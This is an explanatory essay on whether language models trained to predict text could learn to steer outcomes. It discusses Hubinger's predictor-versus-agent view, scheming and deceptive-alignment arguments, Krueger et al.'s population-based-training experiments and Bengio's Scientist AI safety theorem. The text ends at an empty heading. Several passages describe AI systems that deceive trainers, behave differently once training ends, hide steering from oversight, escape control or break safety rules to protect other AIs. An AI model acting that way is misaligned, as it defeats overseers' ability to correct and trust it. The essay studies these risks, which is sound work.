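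Hubinger doesn't excuse the behaviour either. He argues that the distinction matters because it changes what developers have to fix. With a pure predictor, they have to supply a context in which the most likely continuation is a good one, for instance by having the model predict careful human researchers. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the easiest version of the problem they know of, because prediction is a simple objective, but not easy. A model asked for brilliant research from the future might conclude that an AI probably wrote it and then, without anyone noticing, predict a malicious AI.

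In the action log example, the company could begin the log with a record of three earlier replacements, each of which the agent handled helpfully. For a predictor, this record is evidence about the character, so copying becomes less likely. A model with a stake in the outcome might learn from it only what good behaviour looks like. Shanahan and colleagues describe a related test, in which a base model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage, so the dealer lies to each about something different. An investigator who plays both buyers can expose the lies by comparing the conversations.

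*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this reasoning to chat models. On its account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If all of the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from that character, then making the system safe reduces to giving the Assistant safe intentions, which the paper calls "a more constrained problem". Developers can reason about the Assistant much as they would about a person, look for its traits inside the network, or add stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding such stories improved later behaviour.

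Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the Assistant is a mask worn by an alien agent, which they call a shoggoth after a fictional monster. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to serve a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

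One of their experiments compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. In the prompt, a coin flip decides whether the model gets a pleasant maths task (heads) or a request to help poison a city's water (tails), and the text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations of the prompt, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%. We'd expect this if the base model was merely predicting a coin flip and fine-tuning had added a preference, but the experiment covers only one kind of prompt and one pair of models.

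Even in a base model, a character can affect what the predictor writes later. Clement Dumas (2026) recalls stories by base models in which a character produces a magic book and announces that whatever is written in it will shape the rest of the story. The character then writes in the book, the words stay in the context, and the story follows them. A predictor with no incentive to influence the future can therefore simulate a character who wants to influence it and does so through the text.

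Hubinger's estimates suggest how much of the danger the distinction covers. In early 2024 he put the chance that larger-scale pretraining would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. By November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had lowered this to 1–5%, because predictive training had kept producing "a predictor, not an agent" as models grew. His 2024 estimates for the other routes were higher, at 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned character and 20–25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, which he still considered the most worrying. If this one researcher's judgements are roughly right, a guarantee that base models are consequence-blind would remove one of the smaller risks.

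A reader had raised much the same doubt in 2022, when Murphy and Kinniment published their early tests for steering. The reader argued that what matters is the probability of deceptive alignment, and that this type of myopia would probably not be among the five most important risk factors to track. The reader also questioned whether the tests could detect this myopia, because a model can look like it is steering when it is only predicting correctly. For example, if a prompt describes a conversation in which the AI never says anything offensive, a good predictor will avoid words that tend to lead to an insult, because they fit the description badly.

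Murphy and Kinniment's side accepted the example but answered that steering would count as evidence only where the prompt gave no such hint. They defended the property on narrower grounds, arguing that a model that thinks about later words only to predict the next one better is at least plausibly free of instrumental convergence, and that the chance it will simulate an agent with dangerous aims is a different kind of risk to manage.

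## Can a model that was never rewarded for steering do it anyway?

Training can produce behaviour it never rewarded, because it checks a model only on the texts in its dataset, and the model may do something unexpected elsewhere. The post *thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls it "dicey in practice" to declare that a learning algorithm will never do something it has no incentive to do. We may have misjudged what is useful to the system or overlooked a strategy, or the behaviour may be simple enough to arise by chance.

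A language model could come to steer in two main ways. It could learn goals of its own that happen to fit the training data. Or some process other than gradient descent, such as a developer choosing among several trained models, could favour models that steer.

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose model A only predicts text. Model B gives the same probabilities as A on every text in the training set, but when it generates text, it picks words that make the rest easier to predict. The two have the same training loss, so the loss doesn't favor A. Testing them on new human writing wouldn't distinguish them either, because B also predicts that writing well.

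Hubinger and colleagues list several kinds of model that could do well at next-token prediction. One is an agent whose goal is to predict accurately over a long period, and it would accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier. Another has power as its goal and predicts well only to get through training. Developers hope for a third kind, which has a model of the world and outputs whatever its data source would most likely show next. Hubinger and colleagues rule out simpler candidates, such as a loose collection of heuristics, because they expect those to fall behind as models become more capable.

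The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that making a predictor very capable naturally produces B rather than A. (A consequentialist here is a system that chooses whatever best serves its objective, by any route.) A capable predictor makes thousands of internal decisions per second about which inputs to attend to and which computations to run first, and training has shaped all of them to improve accuracy. If the system later discovers that it could also improve accuracy by manipulating people or taking over its computer, we should expect it to use those options too. The post assumes a fixed dataset, so the model couldn't learn manipulation by trial and error. It would have to infer that its predictions influence the world once people use them. The post presents this as a default assumption rather than a confident forecast.

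The weak step in the argument is the move from internal decisions to outputs. During training, a better choice of computation often lowers the loss, but choosing a word for its effect on later text never does. A model could therefore become very good at choosing computations without learning anything about choosing words to influence later text.

### The gradient against steering

One commenter on the post objected that gradient descent would remove steering as it appeared. If part of the network starts to pick words for their later effects, the network's predictions get worse, and the gradient weakens that part. Easier predictions later on could make up for the loss only if there were a credit path from them back to the earlier word choice.

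The consequentialist post's author answered that a capable version of B would behave exactly like A during training, so the gradient would have nothing to penalise. The commenter replied that gradient descent works in small steps, so before reaching a B that always recognises training, it would have to pass through versions that sometimes fail to and steer in the middle of a training text. Those errors might teach the model to hide its steering better, but the commenter thought it would be much easier for a network to stop steering than to learn to plan how to steer without getting caught.

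In the rare-symbol example, raising the probability of "~!@" to one half added 0.69 nats to the loss for each appearance of "this". Suppose a model steers only when it classifies its context as generated text, and it misclassifies training text this way once in a thousand times. The average added loss is then about 0.0007 nats per appearance. The pressure against steering shrinks with the error rate and disappears for a model that never makes the mistake. Gradient descent should therefore remove steering that sometimes occurs during training, but it might not remove steering that never does, if that somehow arose. Distinguishing training from generation would also take up capacity that the network could use for prediction.

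An earlier post, *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, describes how a model might steer by accident. Suppose a model predicts that a newspaper will probably report trouble at a bank and that a run on the bank is unlikely. It then infers that the report would cause a run. It should conclude that a run is more likely than it first estimated. But it could reason backwards, as people often do, and conclude that the report is less likely. It would then be choosing its output partly for the effect. The post expects a model to get this right more often than chance, but finds no way to guarantee that it always will and is unsure what goal such errors would serve. On a fixed text, they would usually just be bad predictions, which training corrects.

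### Does it matter how many steering models there are?

Equal loss alone is a poor reason to expect B. As the commenter pointed out, a model that predicts well in training but crashes as soon as people use it would also match A's loss, and nobody expects training to produce that model.

Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with a counting argument. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers this argument while asking whether AIs will become deceptively aligned. The argument is that a deceptive model, or "schemer", can have almost any long-term goal, while a model that does well honestly needs a fairly specific one. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith doubts the strict form of this argument because it assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to pick any model that scores well.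 He gives more weight to a looser version, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously.

The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn addition. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet the network learned to add. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new problems. When other researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data, the networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training set and did no better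 than random guessing elsewhere. Their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

This is a good reason not to treat the number of possible steering models as evidence that training will find one, but it is weaker evidence that training will find A. A network that has learned addition gives the right answers to new problems, and B likewise predicts new human text correctly. The essay also argues, more relevantly, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Both a schemer and B have to change their behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that training is over.

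Hubinger and colleagues also think deception is less likely in predictors than in other systems, because prediction is a simple goal and training tends to favour simple solutions. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal, even for a system with complete information about the world. A deceptive model could have a much simpler goal and work out what its trainers want only when it needs to, so training might find it more easily. But "minimise log loss" is already about as simple as a goal can be, so a deceptive predictor's goal would be little simpler, if at all.

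However, a predictor also has to represent which stream of data it is predicting, for example "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". A deceptive model could leave this out and make whatever assumption about the data got it the most power, but it would need its own way of measuring success, such as a count of paperclips if its goal were to make paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues think the likelihood of deception depends mainly on whether the data stream or the measure of success is simpler to represent. Bengio and colleagues try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

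### Selection above gradient descent

So far we have considered only gradient descent, but developers may also shape a model by selection. They may train several models and keep the best, or go back to an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy saved partway through training. Any such selection among training runs, settings or checkpoints is an *outer loop*, and it can favour a behaviour that gradient descent does not.

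*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in small experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks could improve its score by modeling its readers more accurately, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

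Krueger et al. draw distinctions that people often miss when they talk about incentives. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. Training based only on the current click hides this incentive, and an outer loop that compares recommenders over a longer period may reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

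In these terms, the steering incentive is absent under teacher forcing, not just hidden. A hidden incentive gives less protection than an absent one, since a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it. The behaviour may also still happen incidentally while the incentive is hidden.

### Two tests

The first test is a prediction task with no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is zero if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise.

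The best prediction at any single step is zero for both numbers, with an average loss of σ² + 1. But a learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ has an average loss of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, because y₁ is then always exactly zero. If σ² is 1, steering cuts the loss from 2 to 1.25. Gradient descent doesn't find this strategy because it reduces only the current step's loss. A positive prediction for y₂ increases that expected loss, so gradient descent pushes the prediction back towards zero. In the experiments, plain gradient descent passed the test.

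The researchers then kept the same loss function but added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. It copies both their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate, and makes random changes to the settings. Here it ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of the interval, so a learner whose earlier prediction for y₂ happened to be above 0.5 had an advantage. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed the test.

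The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. In each round, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous round's.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent therefore averages −0.5 per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The agent learned with REINFORCE, but with later rewards left out of the gradient, so an action got no credit for its effect on later rewards. The agent should therefore defect, and it failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected. Without population-based training, agents almost always passed. With it, they often failed, especially when the population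 was large and the intervals were short.

### Two causes of failure

Part of the explanation is that an outer loop can evaluate behaviour over a longer period than the learner does. Cooperators collect more reward than defectors over several rounds, so the outer loop keeps them. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that adjusted the agent according to its total reward over the interval. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

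However, population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step when it ranked agents by a single reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, so it tends to be in the better situation.

They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector drops to the bottom of the ranking, earning −0.5 because it defected in the previous round. A defector therefore outranks the cooperators only in its first round.

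This correlation can cause failure without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They gave future rewards no weight and had the agent act at random 10% of the time. Each estimate was the average reward the agent had received for that action. If each action had followed cooperation half the time and defection half the time, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

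But the agent tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. When it defects for a while, its estimate for defecting falls below its estimate for cooperating, and it switches back. In 3 of 5 runs with different random seeds, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, and both estimates stayed around −0.07. In runs where the agent learned to defect, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

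Of 30 runs, including the original five, 10 failed. Runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000 also failed. But the failures depended on an unusual starting point, in which the agent had one artificial memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and its first round followed a cooperative move. Without a starting point of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that giving no weight to the future doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how often such failures occur in practice.

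Both causes require the learner's actions to affect its later situation, so neither can operate under teacher forcing.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves them to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit, so a learner can no longer gain over its rivals by investing in its own future.

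In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation.

Context swapping didn't work in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate faster, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Adding context swapping to population-based training had no clear effect on these changes,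 and using it without population-based training slowed learning. The researchers thought context swapping was unsuitable here because each copy of the environment developed a different audience, so a strategy that worked in one might not work in the next.

### Choosing among language models

Language model developers also compare checkpoints, learning rates and mixtures of training data, and keep whichever works best. Choosing by log loss on a fixed set of human texts adds no incentive to steer. But if developers rate text that each candidate writes, an early word can improve the score of everything that follows. For example, a checkpoint that tends to start its answers with a method it is good at may get more of them right, even if it predicts human writing slightly less well.

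That would be harmless and even useful. Selection would be more worrying if developers ranked models by what happens after release, because a model could then do well by making its users easier to please or predict. Bengio and colleagues rule this out in their design for a safe predictor by requiring consequence-invariant training. The requirement covers the choice of checkpoints as well as the loss function and the updates, so developers may compare checkpoints only by measures based on the fixed dataset, not by how many errors they made after deployment.

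A single round of selection is limited by how often training produces the trait being selected. If a trait appears in a fraction *p* of training runs, the chance that at least one of N runs has it is no more than N × *p*. For example, if one run in a million produces a model that steers, a developer who trains a hundred models and keeps the best one has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping one that steers, even if the ranking strongly favours steering. Repeated selection can be much more powerful, particularly if each round starts from the weights of the previous winners.

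Population-based training repeats the selection many times within one run, and the experiments used up to 1,000 learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's policy was a single number, initialized at random, so the outer loop could select cooperators from the start. Checkpoints from one language model run probably differ much less in how they steer, if they steer at all. So the experiments' resemblance to current practice doesn't show that choosing checkpoints makes large language models steer.

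The recommender simulation gives some reason to think that capability matters. Population-based training changed the audience less than plain training did at low accuracy, and more only once accuracy passed 60%. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before an outer loop can exploit the learner's influence on its inputs. Krueger later proposed adapting the prisoner's dilemma test to language models.

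## Can the safety claim be made into a theorem?

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published the most complete attempt so far to turn this kind of argument into mathematics. Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. The Predictor differs from an ordinary language model in several ways, but both learn from a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues work out what else would have to be true for such a system to be safe.

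### What training may not reward

The paper's Requirement 3.36 forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This applies whether those consequences have happened or the developers only predict or want them.

The rule forbids choosing checkpoints by their accuracy after release, since the most accurate one may have influenced the events it forecast. LawZero compares such a checkpoint to a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The footballer can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly. Requirement 3.36 would also forbid using a simulation to guess which checkpoint would do better after release.

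The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that training would ask "how likely is Y if you answer q?" for many values of q. The Predictor's score depends on how well it answers each question, and it can't choose the q that would make its forecast come true. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these questions is still an open problem.

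### Swapping equally likely futures

Requirement 3.36 describes the training program. Bengio and colleagues also define, by relabelling futures, a mathematical property that a predictor or a training process either has or lacks.

Suppose a council will build a hospital in either Ashford or Birchwood, and nothing in the past favours one over the other. Swapping the two towns in every possible future turns each future into another that is equally likely, and leaves the past unchanged. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if no swap of this kind changes its answers. Such a predictor must give "the hospital goes to Ashford" the same probability as "the hospital goes to Birchwood".

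A training objective is consequence-invariant if swapping the futures in a predictor's answers never changes its score. If developers want the hospital in Ashford and give a bonus to predictors whose release makes Ashford more likely, their objective fails this test, because the swap would turn a predictor that earns the bonus into one that doesn't. A whole training process meets the condition if each update treats a predictor and its swapped version alike.

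The ideal that the Predictor is supposed to approach, the Bayesian posterior, passes. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a *prior*, which gives every possible world a probability before any evidence, and then conditions on the data. Write P₀ for the prior, D for the dataset, and P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D) for the posterior probability of y given x. If σ is a relabelling, then

P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D) = P(y | x)

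The middle step works because σ doesn't change the past, so the dataset stays the same, and because σ preserves every prior probability. The posterior therefore assigns equal probability to futures that are equally probable under the prior and equally consistent with the past.

A predictor can pass the test without being good, since one that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant. Developers can't require invariance of a half-trained network, because it will make lopsided errors from the start, so the paper imposes the condition on training instead. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes breaks both the formal condition and Requirement 3.36, but they leave the exact relationship between the two for future work. They also concede that the formal condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

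### Steering a random walk

The paper's main example is a walk along the whole numbers, in which a marker moves one step right or left at each turn. The Predictor states the probability of a step to the right. The system releases that number, which then becomes the true probability, kept between 0.25 and 0.75. Any prediction within those limits is therefore correct, so a predictor judged only on accuracy could steer the marker toward any number.

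Now swap left and right in every future, both in the random numbers that decide the steps and in the released predictions. The mirrored futures are just as likely as the originals, so an invariant predictor Q must satisfy

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z)

In particular, its prediction at zero must be 0.5. The table shows the predictions that three steering rules would make at five positions.

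| Marker's position | −7 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Invariant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer to 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Steer to 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Steer to the nearer of 5 and −5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

A predictor that steers to 5 from everywhere has to predict 0.75 at both 3 and −3, and those add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The same problem arises for any nonzero target.

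Zero is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't prevent the predictor from drawing the marker there. Under the second rule, the marker spends a third of its time at exactly zero and 78% within one step of it. If the predictor always predicted 0.5, the marker would on average be about eight steps from zero after a hundred turns. The third rule also passes. A marker that starts at zero is equally likely to be drawn to 5 or to −5, so the predictor doesn't affect which side the marker goes to, but it still strongly influences where the marker ends up.

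More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle and the marker starts at a random one. Every rotation of the circle is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant predictor can't steer to any particular position.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, before deployment, all released predictions are equally likely. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the system releasing the "steer to 5" predictions, those predictions would be the posterior, and they would count as invariant. Outside such toy cases, the strength of the protection depends on how many equally likely alternatives an outcome has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a "critical caveat" but don't analyse it.

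### The theorem and its proof

Invariant training removes one reason for a dangerous predictor to appear, but training could still produce one by accident. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability of this.

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. Before releasing an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of that event. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system withholds the number. The guardrail explicitly evaluates consequences, which Requirement 3.36 allows because the evaluation happens after training and doesn't change the Predictor.

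A predictor is *dangerous* if, even with the guardrail in place, deploying it raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A dangerous predictor must misjudge harm itself, because otherwise the guardrail would stop it.

Next, sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the ideal. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply that fraction by within any band. The theorem says that, at every step of training,

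probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

Suppose there are two bands. With random weights, one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the high-loss band and one in ten billion in the low-loss band, so R is one in a billion. If C is 1,000, training can raise these fractions to at most one in a million and one in ten million. If 10% of training runs are now in the high-loss band and 90% in the low-loss band, the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is at most

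0.1 × 0.000001 + 0.9 × 0.0000001 = 0.00000019

which is below C × R, or 0.000001. The general proof does the same thing with any number of bands. The fraction in each band is at most C × R, so their weighted average is too.

All the difficulty is in the assumption that C is finite, which the paper calls Requirement 5.23. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as "algebraic" once a reader accepts that assumption. Any finite C meets the requirement, even one too large to be useful. If C were a billion in the example above, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1.

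### Are R and C small?

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. Harming 100 people might require the guardrail to approve 100 bad messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio similarly argued that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

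The paper offers this number only as an illustration. Independence is a doubtful assumption for a neural network because the network uses the same weights for every answer. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, R would be at least 0.001. The paper concedes in an appendix that R can be much larger if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely with little change in its loss.

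The argument for a small C is that training has no signal pointing towards harm. Gradient descent could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that affects training, such as the size of their gradients. The rarity of these predictors doesn't rule this out, because training can find very rare functions, as it did in the addition example. The appendix has separate terms for how far random initialisation and training depart from a neutral count, but nobody has measured either.

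Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claims by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute a small R. They also suggest checking whether gradients or other features of training predict which of these networks are dangerous. If they do, that would suggest a large C. However, a failed search would prove little, because networks with random weights nearly all have a high loss, and researchers would learn little from sampling them about the low-loss bands where training ends up.

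The paper also has to assume that an ideal system, one using the exact posterior, would stay within the overall risk limit. This is necessary because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, a thousand answers could raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The paper measures risk by the posterior, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors.

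So far there is little evidence from outside the paper. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, doubts that the method would work and predicts that even a successful version would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. But it responds to an earlier proposal, and no detailed critique of the theorem seems to have appeared by late 2026. Experiments are missing as well. LawZero's online research list showed no tests of a trained Predictor in late November, although it also left out the July paper and so may be incomplete. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

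### Which parts carry over to ordinary pretraining?

Ordinary pretraining on human text satisfies Requirement 3.36 if developers also choose checkpoints by their log loss on fixed text. Fornasiere and colleagues agree that a model fitted to human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but add that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily give it goals. The proof about the posterior also applies, because it uses only the prior and the fixed dataset, so an ideal Bayesian predictor of raw web pages would be just as indifferent between equally likely futures.

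Bengio and colleagues don't think a fixed dataset is enough, so they also require developers to mark every record as either an observed fact or a claim that somebody made. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as who said what, for instance that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The Predictor then has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the claim is true. If the web filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to generate that claim, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who wrote the pages.

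The marking is also meant to stop the Predictor from picking up human motives. The paper argues that learning to imitate human writing plausibly includes imitating human drives such as self-preservation. This is one reason the design starts from random weights instead of a pretrained language model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that such imitation could explain why some current AIs break safety rules to protect other AIs, even when this doesn't help with the user's task. Fine-tuning may also have contributed.

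The theorem is much harder to transfer. Its inequality would hold for any training process with a suitable C and R, but the reasons for expecting a small R depend on the rest of the design. The Predictor's loss is supposed to measure its distance from the ideal on every question it could receive, including questions about harm. In ordinary pretraining, the loss covers only the training texts, so sorting models by loss wouldn't separate a pure predictor from one that steers only when it generates text. The Predictor's designers would face a version of this problem too, because nobody can compute the exact posterior and training has to approach it indirectly.

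More fundamentally, the rarity argument treats danger as a departure from the ideal, but a language model can produce dangerous text by predicting accurately, as in the office-agent example. This kind of danger doesn't require 10,000 coordinated errors, and better training doesn't remove it.

Even a perfect Predictor could reproduce the problem. The paper claims that the Predictor would contain all the information an ordinary language model has about the next token. Developers could ask it for the probability that a text beginning "So long and thanks for" continues with "all", and do the same for every other token. They could then sample a token, add it to the text and ask again. If they did this for a text written by a schemer, the sampled words would form the schemer's plan, even though each probability was accurate. The design relies on the guardrail and on limits to the questions people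 may ask to prevent this.

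## What changes when a model reads its own output?

A model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so generation doesn't create a steering incentive by itself, but it does change the contexts the model predicts from. In Huszár's formula for a two-token text, errors on the second token are weighted by how often the first token occurs in the data. During generation, the first token appears as often as the model writes it. Suppose a garbled opening occurs in one human text in a million, but the model produces it once in a thousand. The model's predictions after that opening then matter a thousand times more in use than in training. If the opening never occurs in the data, training doesn't directly constrain those predictions, and they depend on how the model generalises from other text.

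When a model reads its own output, it would need two things to steer deliberately: a reason to prefer some later texts to others, and a way to tell which words lead to them. Even without these, its writing may drift from what a person would have written.

### How errors compound

The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, where a learner predicts an expert's next action from recorded demonstrations. Next-token prediction is a special case, with human authors as the experts. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's mistakes can compound, because each action affects the situations it faces next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into,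 and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The chance that the learner makes at least one mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be in situations that no expert demonstrated, and it could lose up to 1 per step for up to T steps, for a total loss of at most T. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this maximum loss gives T²ε.

Costs really can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes is

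T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε + 1/2

The formula applies to a sequence made up of two symbols in which each answer depends on the one before, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. When ε is 0.01, a learner that reads its own answers makes on average about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100 steps. If it always read the correct previous symbol, it would average 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

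A mistake does less damage in most prose than in a proof, where one dropped minus sign can ruin everything after it. Ross and colleagues measure this damage with a number u, the most that one mistake could add to the total loss if an expert took over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs at rate ε in the situations it creates for itself, the added loss over T steps is at most uTε. When an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the added loss grows only in proportion to length.

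The T² bound also measures training error by counting right and wrong predictions, whereas language models train on log loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that log loss can do better if the learner can represent the expert exactly, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one set of weights serves every step. The number of demonstrations needed to reach a given overall performance then grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. Human authors don't meet the second condition, since two people will continue the same sentence differently. For such experts, the number can still grow with the square of the length unless mistakes are recoverable. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Results for small language-generation tasks were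 similar but less clear-cut.

The first assumption fails for language models too, since no network represents the distribution of all web text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then compound again. They construct cases where one available model stays close to the true distribution at any length, but next-token training selects another whose squared distance from it grows with the length of the text. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A known statistical method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

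These results describe what can happen, but a common simplified calculation makes it sound inevitable. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 0.866. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss this calculation and point out that such a model may still predict well at each step, so a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) bases a theory of declining quality on the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which would have to be tested on real models.

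### Do models recover from their mistakes?

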